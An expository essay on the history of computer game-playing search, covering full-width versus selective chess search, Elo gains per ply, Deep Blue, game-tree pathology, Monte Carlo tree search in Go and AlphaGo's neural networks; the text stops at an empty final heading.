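Shannon divided chess programs into two types. Type A, also known as full-width search, examines every legal move to a fixed depth, while type B examines only selected moves, to varying depths. Shannon preferred type B because a type A program wastes nearly all of its time on pointless moves, and strong players consider only a few moves. He therefore proposed a function that would rate each move before the program searched it, with high marks for checks, captures and attacks and low marks for most other moves. The rating a move needed would rise as the search went deeper, so the program would follow fewer and fewer branches.

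Many early programs followed this advice. Then David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University, whose selective program had won the American computer championship in 1971 and 1972, replaced it with a full-width one. Wall (2020), in *CHESS x.x Chess Program*, describes this as a major turning point and says they made the change to take advantage of faster computers. Their new program, Chess 4.0, won the 1973 championship with three wins and a draw. In January 1974 it tied for third place in a tournament with 50 human players, with a performance rating of 1736, roughly that of a decent club player.

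Type B programs are risky because they have to judge a move before they know what it leads to. A sacrifice looks like a blunder until the follow-up appears, and Shannon had already warned against discarding such moves. The risk also grows with the length of the line. If a filter keeps the right move 95% of the time at each ply, it keeps a whole ten-ply line only about 60% of the time. Alpha-beta search also skips most of the tree, but only branches that cannot change the result, so full-width programs could search far fewer positions without this risk.

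Berliner disagreed, for good reasons. Chess programs had hardly improved between 1968 and 1973, which suggested that the usual approach was close to its limit. The best programs searched about 5 plies, while Berliner reckoned that a master needs to look 14 or more plies ahead at least once a game. Berliner's own program, CAPS-II, used knowledge about attacks and defences to choose its moves. It examined only 1.5 to 3 moves per position and regularly reached 10 plies. It solved deep tactical problems that its rivals could not, but it failed on some problems that a shallow full-width search would have solved, and it did not play complete games well.

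Full-width programs kept improving as computers got faster. At the 1980 world computer championship, Belle, a special-purpose machine with a full-width search, tied with Chaos, one of the last strong selective programs. Belle won the playoff convincingly, and Marsland calls this perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of knowledge. One playoff is weak evidence, but others reached the same conclusion. Cray Blitz, the 1983 champion, began as a selective program, and its programmers dropped the selection once they had a fast enough computer.

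Programs later returned to selective search in more careful forms, such as null-move pruning, where the program lets one side pass. If that side is still doing very well after a shallower search, the program skips the rest of the branch, because a real move would normally be even better than a pass. In 1991, Marsland considered most ways of discarding moves unreliable but thought this one was promising. Although looking at bad moves isn't useful in itself, full-width search prevailed from the 1970s into the 1990s because it was the safest way to use the available speed.

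### How much strength another ply buys

Ken Thompson, who built Belle with Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories, measured the value of depth by playing the machine against an otherwise identical copy that searched one ply deeper. *a short history of computer chess* puts Belle's speed at about 180,000 positions a second, from some $20,000 worth of chips, when supercomputers managed about 5,000. It also says that searching an extra ply requires a machine about five times as fast. This is close to the best case for alpha-beta search with 35 moves per position, where each ply multiplies the work by about √35, or 5.9.

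Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, collects the results of Thompson's experiments and later ones like them.

| Year | Program | Depths in plies | Games per match | Average Elo gain per ply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 3 to 8 | 20 | 246 |
| 1983 | Belle | 4 to 9 | 20 | 217 |
| 1990 | Hitech | 4 to 9 | 16 | 195 |
| 1990 | Lotech | 4 to 9 | 16 | 232 |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 4 to 9 | 20 | 228 |
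| 1997 | The Turk | 3 to 9 | 80 | 200 |

Each extra ply added about 200 Elo points, enough for the deeper version to score about 76% against the shallower one. If computers double in speed every two years, the fivefold increase needed for another ply takes less than five years. A programmer could therefore expect about 200 points every five years without learning anything new about chess. Lotech, a version of Hitech with less chess knowledge, gained more from each ply, as one would expect if search can replace knowledge.

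These numbers are much less precise than they look. If one version beats another 15–5, the formula for Elo ratings puts it 191 points ahead. With Heinz's method of calculating the margin of error, the true gap could be from about 40 to 480 points. The experiments left little doubt that depth helps, but they were too small to show whether the tenth ply helps as much as the fourth. Heinz estimated that showing this would take at least 1,000 games per match.

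Heinz ran such matches with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the day. In each of seven matches, one copy searched a ply deeper than the other, with nominal depths from 5 to 12 plies. Fritz kept its usual extensions and pruning, so it searched some lines deeper or less deeply than the nominal depth. Both copies played each opening once as White and once as Black. *Self-Play* (Haworth, 2003) gives the final results, with 3,000 games in each match.

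| Depths in plies | Deeper version wins | Draws | Deeper version loses | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 134 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 115 |
| 11 against 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 92 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 84 |

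An extra ply was worth about half as much at 12 plies as at 6. Haworth compared every second match (6, 8, 10 and 12 plies, for example) to avoid any difference between odd and even depths, and calculated with more than 99.9% confidence that the decline is real. As depth increased, the deeper version won fewer games and drew more, but it still lost about one in nine. Haworth could not explain why the losses stayed level. One plausible reason for the extra draws is that both copies made fewer losing mistakes as they searched deeper, so the deeper version had fewer to exploit.

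This was one program playing against itself, so the gains may not carry over to other opponents. The value of an extra ply also depends on how heavily the engine prunes. According to a reply in jack512's forum thread *Computer Chess Strength*, an extra ply is worth about 50 points for later engines, but often takes less than twice the time because they prune so heavily.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue is the best-known product of this approach. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe the machine they built at IBM and its predecessors. In 1988 one of these, Deep Thought, became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, when it searched about 700,000 positions a second. The first Deep Blue had 216 special chess chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions a second. It played Kasparov in February 1996 and was level at 2–2 after four games, but Kasparov won the last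 two and took the match 4–2.

The 1997 machine had 480 chips, attached to a computer with 30 processors. One processor searched the first few plies and passed the resulting positions to the others. They searched a few plies more and passed the new positions to the chips, which typically searched the last four or five plies and then ran a quiescence search. Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Together the chips could in theory examine about a billion, but dividing a search among so many chips is inefficient, and the machine averaged 126 million a second in match searches longer than a minute.

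In three minutes, Deep Blue searched every line to an average depth of 12.2 plies. At its average speed, it examined about 23 billion positions in that time, while an ideal alpha-beta search of 12 plies would need 3.7 billion. Imperfect move ordering explains some of the difference, but much of it was deliberate. Campbell and colleagues wanted to search some lines much more deeply than others, because Deep Thought had lost a correspondence game to Mike Valvo, who had clearly seen further ahead. They relied on the full-width search to guard against simple errors and used the equivalent of about two plies to follow selected lines further.

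To choose those lines, the program gave credit for forcing moves and forced replies, such as a move that was much better than every alternative or one that answered a serious threat. To detect a threat, the program let one side pass and checked whether that side then lost quickly. Once a line had collected enough credit, the program searched it deeper. Deep Blue thus combined the full-width search of a type A program with the selective search of a type B program. In tests on two positions from the 1997 match, a smaller version of the machine followed some lines for an estimated 30 to 40 plies during a nominal 12-ply search.

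Deep Blue's evaluation function also had far more than Shannon's six or seven terms. The chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, each with its own value, and added up the values of those present. Some were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square. Others, such as those for rooks, depended on several things at once. A rook's value depended on whether pawns stood in its column, whose pawns they were, what protected them and how close the column was to the centre. If a pawn in the rook's way could capture an enemy pawn and so clear the column, the rook got about half the value of an open column. Campbell and colleagues say this feature was critically important in the second game against Kasparov in 1997.

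On an ordinary computer, each additional pattern the evaluation checks for slows down the search, so a better evaluation can make a program play worse. Deep Blue's chips took the same time to evaluate a position no matter how many of their patterns the programmers used. The programmers still had to choose the value of each pattern, mostly by hand. A check with an automatic tool showed that their values for pawns sheltering the king had been consistently too low.

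After losing in 1996, the team decided the search was good enough and spent the vast majority of its time on the evaluation function. It increased the number of patterns from about 6,400 to over 8,000, and many of the new ones were responses to mistakes against Kasparov or in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Benjamin and other grandmasters also prepared a book of about 4,000 opening positions. In May 1997, Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½.

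Six games are too few to tell how much each change contributed, but the experiments with depth allow a rough estimate. The new machine was about twice as fast. If searching one ply deeper requires five times the speed, doubling the speed adds about 0.4 plies. At the 84 rating points Fritz gained from its twelfth ply, that comes to about 35 rating points, which would raise the expected score over six games by only about 0.3 points. Deep Blue's score rose by 1½. Luck or Kasparov's form could account for the rest, but it would be odd to credit the chips alone. The term "brute force" describes the search of 126 million positions a second but leaves out the year spent working on the evaluation, including how to value a rook.

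The evaluation was still rough. It was a sum of values that people had mostly chosen by judgement, and Campbell and colleagues considered the tuning far from complete. Today's engines learn their evaluations instead.

### When looking deeper makes play worse

Searching deeper with the minimax method doesn't guarantee better moves. Around 1980, Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently found that under some fairly natural assumptions, deeper search makes a program's judgement worse. Nau called this game-tree pathology. In *Decision Quality as a Function of Search Depth on Game Trees* (1983), he proved that on infinitely many game trees, searching deeper makes the choice of move increasingly random, as long as the search doesn't reach the end of the game.

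A simple model shows how this can happen. Every position has two legal moves, and there are no draws. The evaluation function labels each position at the bottom of the search as won or lost for the player to move, and it is wrong 1% of the time. Whether a position is won has nothing to do with whether its neighbour is. Suppose also that 38% of positions are lost for the player to move, the one proportion that stays the same from level to level. Errors then move up the tree as follows:

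1. In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. If the program misjudges either of them, it will think it can win. There are two chances to go wrong, so the error rate roughly doubles.
2. In a won position with only one winning move, the program goes wrong if it misjudges that move. The error rate stays about the same.
3. In a won position where both moves win, the program has to misjudge both, which hardly ever happens.

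In this model, 76% of won positions have only one winning move. Searching two plies therefore multiplies the error rate by about 2 × 0.76, or 1.53. The rate grows from 1% with no search to 1.5% after two plies, 5.1% after eight and 7.5% after ten. A player who applied the evaluation function directly would judge the position more accurately than one who searched ten plies first.

Chess programs don't behave like this. The version of Fritz that searched deeper won all seven matches. Researchers have offered two main explanations, and both contradict assumptions in the model.

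One reason is that neighbouring positions in chess are alike. A player usually has many winning moves when a queen ahead and none when a queen behind. In the model, every two plies of search multiply the error rate by about 2q, where q is the proportion of won positions that have only one winning move. The error rate therefore shrinks if q is below one half, and if q were a quarter, it would halve every two plies.

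This argument is harder to make with 35 moves instead of two. Misjudging any of the 35 resulting positions can make a lost position look won, and deeper search reduces errors only if fewer than one in 35 won positions depends on a single move. Chess probably doesn't meet that condition. But errors are also unevenly distributed. An evaluation function often misjudges close positions but rarely mistakes a position a queen down for a win, so most of the 35 moves add little risk of error.

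The other explanation is that evaluations become more reliable deeper in the tree, because positions there are closer to the end of the game. In the two-move model, the evaluation's error rate would have to fall by about a third every two plies just to cancel the growth. A typical game lasts 80 plies, so searching two more doesn't bring the end much closer, and the explanation seems weak for chess in general. It works better for tactics. In the position with the rook on d1, a three-ply search replaces an estimate of +0.7 with a checkmate, which needs no estimate. Searching to the end of an exchange of pieces likewise replaces an unreliable count with a reliable one.

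Nau tested how much it matters that neighbouring positions have similar values, using two artificial games with exact rules, perfect information, no chance during play and two opposed players. In one, invented by Judea Pearl, the players start with a board of randomly placed ones and zeros. They take turns cutting it in half and throwing one half away, and the last remaining square decides who wins. Neighbouring positions in this game can have unrelated values, and deeper minimax search made play worse. In the other game, each move adds or subtracts a point and the final total decides the winner, so positions a move apart have similar prospects. Deeper search did not make play worse in that game.

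## Why random playouts worked for Go where chess methods failed

Go has the same formal properties as chess, yet Go programs that relied on alpha-beta search and a rough evaluation could barely beat beginners. People usually attribute this to Go's high branching factor, which makes deep search impractical.

The small board shows that this is only part of the reason. Beginners often learn on a 9-by-9 grid. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) gives about 10^38 positions for this board, against 10^45 for chess. Rémi Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* says the number of legal moves per position is also similar to chess. But chess methods had failed on this board too, and in 2006 experienced players still easily beat the best programs.

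### No equivalent of counting pieces

A chess program that only counts pieces will usually be right about who is winning if one side is a queen ahead. Counting stones in Go gives little indication of who is winning, because all stones are alike and the players take turns adding them. The result depends on which stones will survive. If ten black stones are dead, Black loses ten points and White gains ten, which is more than enough to decide most games between good players.

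A black group is safe if it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes. White would have to fill both to capture the group, but a white stone in either eye would have no liberties and would capture nothing, so the move is illegal. Most groups in the middle of a game don't have two eyes yet. Whether a group can still make them depends on how the fighting goes, and sometimes on stones far away. In a ladder, for example, one player chases a string diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it at every move. The chase can last dozens of plies, and a single stone near the far edge can decide whether the string escapes.

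A lead in territory is also an unreliable sign of who will win. Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* that the opponent's better strategic position often offsets it, and that a stone placed in the opening can affect the result hundreds of moves later. The best evaluation functions they knew of judged positions about as well as a beginner.

Chess programs also rely on quiet positions, where no captures are pending, as stopping points for their search. Coulom points out that Go has few of these. Even when neither player can capture anything, most positions are still unsettled.

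### Go programs before 2006

Go players measure strength in ranks. Amateurs start at about 30 kyu, rise to 1 kyu, and then go from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. In a game between amateurs of different ranks, the weaker player takes Black and puts extra stones on the board before the game starts, about one for each rank of difference.

The first Go program, from 1968, could barely beat a beginner, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. From 1987 the Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered over a million US dollars for a program that could beat trainee professionals without a handicap, and smaller prizes for wins with a handicap. When the sponsorship ended after the 2001 tournament, programs had won only the prizes for handicaps of 11 stones or more.

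Even an 11-stone handicap overstated the programs' strength, because people who knew a program's weaknesses could give it far more stones and still win. In 1998 Martin Müller, a Go programmer and 6-dan amateur, gave 29 stones to The Many Faces of Go and won by six points. Müller wrote in the University of Alberta's *Two Representative Computer Go Games* that most of the program's moves were quite reasonable. Its main mistake was to fight a stronger player on even terms instead of playing safely to keep some of its enormous lead. A few months later, the same program won the Ing Cup, a leading tournament for Go programs.

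These programs combined patterns and rules of thumb with small searches of local fights. Unlike chess programs, they gained little from faster computers. The British Go Association says the best programs' methods scaled badly, if at all.

### Playing random games to the end

The method that eventually worked needs no evaluation function. The program plays many quick games, called playouts, from the current position to the end, choosing moves for both sides more or less at random, and averages the results. The physicist Bernd Brügmann tried this with a program called Gobble, and admitted in *Monte Carlo Go* (1993) that the idea may sound ridiculous at first. Competent players would never play such games, so it is odd that the results help to evaluate the position.

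Random playouts work in Go partly because the games end by themselves. Every move adds a stone, so the board fills up. Brügmann needed only one extra rule, which barred players from filling one of a group's last two eyes. Without it, random players would keep destroying their own safe groups, and the board would keep emptying. At the end, the program counts the points, so the result of each playout is exact even though the moves were bad.

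Stones also stay where the players put them, so a good point is often worth having whether a player takes it on move 5 or move 50. Gobble therefore gave each point the average result of all the games in which Black was the first to play there, at any stage. After 10,000 random games from an empty 9-by-9 board, the centre had a value of 5.2 points and the corners between 0.9 and 2.1. Go teachers tell beginners not to start in the corner of a small board, and Gobble's values, calculated from the rules alone, agree with that advice.

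Random playouts give much less information of this kind in chess. Two random players seldom checkmate each other, so most of their games are draws, and a piece that reaches a good square will probably leave it a few moves later.

Gelly and colleagues point out that averaging also helps against opponents who make mistakes. A position where almost any sensible play wins gets a higher average than one where only a single line wins, even though both have the same exact value.

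The results are noisy, however. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so a hundred times as many playouts make the average only ten times as accurate. If the scores of random games vary by about 100 points, measuring a move's value to within one point takes around 10,000 games, and Brügmann's 1993 PC played only a few hundred in about a minute.

Gobble reached about 25 kyu on the small board. This is weak, but better than a beginner after a first few games, whom Brügmann put at 30 to 35 kyu. It lost many points by making useless threats. A human opponent would answer such a threat at once, but the random opponent in the playouts often didn't, so threats scored well. Coulom's *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go* reports that nobody took the program seriously.

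### Monte Carlo tree search

More playouts can't cure Gobble's habit of making pointless threats, because they only measure more precisely how well a move does against a bad opponent. The opponent has to get better as the search goes on. Monte Carlo tree search does this by keeping a game tree in memory, with the number of playouts that have passed through each position and how many of them each side won. It repeats four steps:

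1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree, choosing moves for both players that have done well so far, until it leaves the part it has stored.
2. **Expansion.** It adds the new position to the tree.
3. **Playout.** It plays from there to the end of the game with random or simple moves.
4. **Backing up.** It adds the result to the counts of every position it passed through in the tree, and forgets the rest of the playout.

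Each playout takes very little time, so the program can repeat these steps many thousands of times per move. It can also stop at any moment and play the best move found so far.

Selection is the difficult step. A program that always chose the move with the best record might abandon a good move after one unlucky playout, while a program that tried all moves equally would waste most of its time. Gamblers have the same problem with a row of slot machines whose payouts they don't know, and mathematicians had already worked out good strategies for them. One of these, called UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), gives each move a score and chooses the highest:

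score = W/N + c × √(ln t / N)

Here N is the number of playouts that began with this move, W is the number of those that the player to move won, and t is the total number of playouts for all moves in the position. The first term is the move's win rate. The second is a bonus for moves with few playouts, whose win rates are still uncertain, and the constant c scales this bonus.

Coulom, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, gives an example with three moves and 30 playouts. With c = 1, the scores are:

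| Move | Wins / playouts | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 / 9 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 1.06 |
| B | 2 / 6 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| C | 14 / 15 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 1.41 |

The next playout goes to C. B scores higher than A despite its lower win rate, because B's rate is based on six playouts and is less certain than A's, which is based on nine. If C keeps winning at the same rate, it gets about 50 more playouts before its bonus shrinks and B's grows enough for the program to try B again.

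In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed applying this formula at every position in the tree, a method known as UCT. They proved that, with enough playouts, the averages converge on the values that minimax would give. The averages include bad replies, which minimax ignores, but these count for less and less because the program chooses both sides' moves by their record. Suppose a white move loses to one of Black's 20 replies and wins against the other 19. If the program tried all the replies equally often, White would appear to win 95% of the time. Instead, it tries Black's winning reply more and more often, and once 900 out of 1,000 playouts have gone to that reply, White's average is down to 10%. Gelly and colleagues warn that convergence can take a very long time.

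Coulom had developed a similar method, with a different selection formula, for a program called Crazy Stone. He tested averaging on 1,500 positions from 9-by-9 games by comparing the estimate after a given number of playouts with a better estimate after twice as many. After 128 playouts, averaging made positions look about 3 points worse than they were for the player to move. Using the value of the best move, as minimax does, made them look 37 points better, because with so few playouts per move, the one that looks best is usually the luckiest. After 262,144 playouts, both methods were within a point on average, and using the best move had become slightly more accurate. Crazy Stone therefore started with averages and gradually moved toward minimax.

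Luck also matters when the program finally chooses its move. Schaeffer and colleagues compare a move that has won 7 playouts out of 10 with one that has won 65,000 out of 100,000. The second is the safer choice despite its lower win rate, so programs usually play the move with the most wins.

### Getting to the full board

Crazy Stone won the 9-by-9 event at the 2006 Computer Olympiad. In Coulom's own tests it still lost most games to GNU Go, a traditional program, but its win rate rose from 25% with four minutes per game to 36% with sixteen, so Go programmers finally had a method that could make use of faster computers. Most of Crazy Stone's losses came from long tactical sequences such as ladders, which GNU Go handled easily. It won games by evaluating the whole board better than GNU Go did.

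Coulom didn't think searching the whole board this way was reasonable on the 19-by-19 grid. A year later another French program, MoGo, was beating traditional programs at that size.

MoGo got more information from each playout by returning to Brügmann's idea that a good point is good at any stage. Plain tree search evaluates a move using only playouts that start with it. MoGo also counted playouts in which the same player made the move later. In an example from Gelly and colleagues, only one playout started with a certain move, and it lost. The move appeared at some point in nine playouts, and seven of those were wins. The estimate from all nine is less reliable, since a move that saves a group now may be useless ten moves later, so MoGo gave it less weight as more playouts started with the move. The extra information was so useful that MoGo played best with the exploration constant c set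 to zero.

MoGo also used simple patterns to choose some local replies in its playouts, such as saving stones from capture, so the playouts weren't purely random. Gelly and colleagues report that stronger playouts can make a program weaker. A more predictable player repeats the same mistake in every playout, while random mistakes by the two sides tend to cancel out.

### Results against professionals

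Programs reached professional level first on the small 9-by-9 board. MoGo beat a professional there in a fast game in 2007, and Fuego beat Zhou Junxun, a top professional, in an even game in 2009. On the full board, programs still needed handicaps. The table lists some of their wins, with results taken from Gelly and colleagues, the British Go Association and a list at CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science.

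| Year | Program | Professional | Handicap in stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 8, then 7 |
| 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun, 9 dan | 7 |
| 2010 | Zen | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 6 |
| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | 5, then 4 |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Ishida Yoshio, 9 dan | 4 |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone | Yoda Norimoto, 9 dan | 4 |
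| 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | 4 |

A list of wins makes the programs look too good. Zen lost to both Ishida and Yoda despite a four-stone handicap, at the same events where Crazy Stone beat them, and the British Go Association doubts how seriously the professionals took such exhibition games. Ranks on the Go server KGS are based on many more games. The best traditional programs were ranked 6 kyu there. By the time Gelly and colleagues were writing, Zen was 4 dan, which was nine ranks higher and in the top 5% of about 30,000 ranked players.

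Winning margins are misleading too, because a program that counts only wins and losses scores a half-point win the same as a 10-point win. Near the end of the 2014 game against Yoda, Crazy Stone was 10 points ahead on the board. According to the University of Alberta's *Densei-sen, Chofu, Japan 2014*, it then lost 7 of those points by playing inside its own territory, and won by 2½.

Progress slowed after 2012. Zen beat one top professional with a three-stone handicap in 2013, but four stones was still the usual handicap in 2015. That October, Zen lost a match without a handicap 3–1 to Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur.

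### Why the same search did badly at chess

Tree search with playouts didn't work nearly as well in chess. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, blame shallow traps, which are positions where a wrong move lets the opponent force a win within a few plies. The position with White's rook on d1, used earlier to test Shannon's formula, is an example when it is Black's turn. If Black pushes the a-pawn, White can mate in three plies.

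To see how common traps are, Ramanujan and colleagues took 200 games between grandmasters and looked at the positions after 15, 31, 47 and 63 plies. After 47 plies, about 12% of the positions contained a move that would have lost by force within five plies. The grandmasters mostly avoided these moves, but a program has to detect them to do the same.

An alpha-beta search that looks one ply further than the trap will always find it. Ramanujan and colleagues gave UCT the same number of positions to search and recorded its estimates on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). Each row of the table comes from a single position.

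| Plies to the forced loss | UCT's estimate for its best move | UCT's estimate for the trap move | True value of the trap move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 | −1 |

For the longer traps, UCT barely distinguished a losing move from its best one. In another test, the search began right after the losing move, so every playout went through the trap. UCT quickly found the three-ply win but usually missed the longer ones, even after searching ten times as many positions as minimax needed. It spent most of its time on much deeper positions that didn't matter.

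As a rough estimate, if only one of the opponent's 35 moves works at each turn, random play finds a three-ply win, which takes two correct moves by the opponent, about once in 1,200 tries. It finds a five-ply win about once in 43,000 tries and a seven-ply win about once in 1.5 million. Until then, the first winning move looks no better than the others, so the selection formula does not favor it. Even when random play finds the win, one result among thousands barely changes the average, whereas minimax has to reach the win only once.

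Ramanujan and colleagues argue that Go has few such traps, because the winner depends on territory all over the board, and a game can't end suddenly in one line of play and go on for dozens of moves in another. But they measured traps only in chess. Crazy Stone's trouble with ladders shows that Go also has long forced sequences that playouts miss. Missing one in Go usually loses a group of stones, while in chess it can lose the game.

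Chess also has a good evaluation function, which Go lacked, and this rather than traps might explain the difference. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012) report experiments in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* that help to separate the two explanations. They first removed minimax's chess knowledge, so it had to judge unfinished positions by a single random playout. UCT, searching about as many positions, then scored 74% against two-ply minimax and 96% against six-ply minimax. So UCT is the better choice even in chess if nobody knows how to evaluate a position.

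Then they gave UCT the evaluation function of the program GNU Chess in place of playouts. With only 100 evaluations per move, this version scored 85.5% against the one that used 10,000 random playouts. Yet even with 50,000 evaluations, it was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search. Both used the same evaluation function, so the problem lay in how UCT searched.

Two games can therefore share every property in the definition and still suit different kinds of search. Some games suit both kinds. *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning* found that minimax and UCT both play Mancala, a game of moving seeds between pits, quite well.

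A better evaluation function can also change which search works better. Minimax had done poorly at Hex for much the same reasons as at Go, and Monte Carlo tree search had worked better in both games. In *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*, Cohen-Solal (2020) had a program learn an evaluation function by playing against itself, and combined it with a form of minimax that searches the most promising lines deepest. The program beat Mohex 3HNN, the 2018 Computer Olympiad champion, on 11-by-11 and 13-by-13 boards. Minimax had failed at Hex at least partly because nobody had been able to write a good enough evaluation function by hand.

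## What neural networks added to Go and chess programs

Strong Go players can tell who is ahead by looking at the board, so the position must contain evidence of this, but nobody had managed to turn that evidence into a good evaluation function. A neural network can learn to make this judgement from examples. It is a formula with up to hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer gives it a position, compares its output with the right answer, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this millions of times.

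Plaat recalls that game programmers widely considered neural networks too slow and too inaccurate, and that many stubborn students had confirmed this in their master's theses. AlphaGo changed the programmers' minds. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how it combined Monte Carlo tree search with two kinds of network. A policy network gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing, and a value network estimates who will win.

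### Narrowing and shortening the search

A Go game lasts about 150 plies, with about 250 possible moves at each. If a policy network could pick out the five moves worth considering in any position, and a value network could estimate the outcome after 20 plies, a program would have to search about 10¹⁴ sequences of moves instead of about 10³⁶⁰.

| What the program searches | Lines of play |
|---|---|
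| Every move, to the end of the game | 250^150, about 10^360 |
| Five moves per position, to the end of the game | 5^150, about 10^105 |
| Every move, 20 plies deep | 250^20, about 10^48 |
| Five moves per position, 20 plies deep | 5^20, about 10^14 |

Neither network would be enough without the other. The limits of five moves and 20 plies are only illustrative, and AlphaGo has no fixed limits. It searches likely moves sooner and more deeply, and unlikely ones later or never. This makes it less likely to miss a good move than the early selective chess programs, which permanently discarded moves that looked bad at first.

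### The policy network

DeepMind trained the policy network on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games played on the Go server KGS by players ranked 6 to 9 dan. The network learned to predict the move that the human player chose in each position. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). On positions held back for testing, the best version predicted 57.0% of the moves, compared with 44.4% for the best network from any other group. A perfect score is unrealistic because many positions have several good moves. In a similar test, a 6-dan amateur did about as well as the networks.

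The network learned people's habits as well as Go. A version given only the colours of the stones predicted 49.2% of the moves. When it was also given how recently each stone had been played, it predicted 55.7%. Apart from the rules on repetition, the order of earlier moves doesn't affect which move is best, but people presumably tend to answer their opponent's last move.

A network with better predictions could make a weaker program if it took too long to run. A larger network that averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board won 69% of its games against the standard network when neither used search. But it took 55 milliseconds per position, compared with the standard network's 5. When both used AlphaGo's search with the same amount of time, it won only 5%.

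### Why the Go board suits these networks

AlphaGo uses convolutional neural networks, a type first successful at recognising images. Their input is 48 grids of 19 by 19 numbers, which record such things as the colour of each stone and how many liberties its string has. Each layer applies small filters, mostly 3 by 3 points, at every point of the board.

A filter uses the same weights everywhere, so a pattern learned in one corner is recognised in all the others. This works well in Go because stones capture each other by the same rules all over the board. Each layer also combines results from neighbouring points, so after twelve layers the output for a point can depend on stones up to 13 lines away.

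Because the Go board has a fixed size, every position fits the same grids, and every possible move except a pass corresponds to one of 361 outputs. Neither player has hidden information, so programmers can give the network practically everything that determines a position's value. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, so each recorded position provides eight training examples.

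A ladder can run across the whole board, further than information spreads in twelve layers. So the programmers ran a small search to check whether each ladder would work, and included the result in the network's input.

### The value network

A value network learns from positions paired with the results of the games they came from. DeepMind first needed a strong player to produce such games, so it had a copy of the policy network play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each batch of games, the training program changed the copy's weights to make the winners' moves more likely and the losers' less likely. Training took about 1.28 million games and one day on 50 GPUs.

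The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Without using any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an amateur 2-dan program that ran 100,000 playouts per move.

The first attempt to train a value network used the human games from KGS and failed. The 29.4 million positions came from only 160,000 games, or about 184 positions per game. Successive positions differ by a single stone but share the same result, so the network could do well in training by memorising each game's result, a problem called overfitting. The mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and result, was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones.

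DeepMind solved this by generating 30 million new games and taking only one position from each:

1. The network trained on human moves played both sides up to a randomly chosen point.
2. The program played one legal move completely at random, to add variety.
3. The improved policy network played both sides to the end.
4. The position just after the random move went into the training data, along with the result.

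The error was then 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions, so the network had stopped memorising.

The value network estimates the result if the improved policy network plays both sides from a given position, rather than the result of perfect play. A single evaluation was almost as accurate as averaging playouts by the improved policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation. The arrangement of stones therefore gives a usable estimate of who will win, as the usual explanation of computers' success assumes, although computing that estimate took a large network.

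### How AlphaGo's search combined the parts

AlphaGo still used playouts, but it chose the moves in them with a much simpler policy based on small patterns of stones. This policy predicted only 24.2% of human moves, but it took 2 microseconds to choose a move, while the policy network took 3 milliseconds. A playout of 200 moves therefore took less than a millisecond instead of more than half a second.

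When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate and the result of one playout, giving each equal weight. To decide which move to follow next, it gave each move a score and chose the highest:

score = Q + c × P × √t / (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through this move, from −1 (lost) to +1 (won). P is the probability the policy network assigns to the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and t is the total number of trials for all moves in the position. The constant c was 5. The table shows an invented position with three legal moves after 100 trials.

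| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.799 | 80 | +0.10 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.200 | 20 | +0.20 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The search tries B next. The policy network preferred A, but B has done better so far, and results count for more as the bonuses shrink. If the averages for A and B stay the same, the search first tries C only after about 2,400 trials in total. The UCB formula used in earlier Go programs can't compare moves until each has been tried at least once, which takes at least 250 trials when there are 250 moves.

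The network trained on human moves worked better as the source of P than the improved network, even though the improved network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose a variety of promising moves, while the improved network concentrates on a single best move. A search benefits from several candidates to compare.

### What each part contributed

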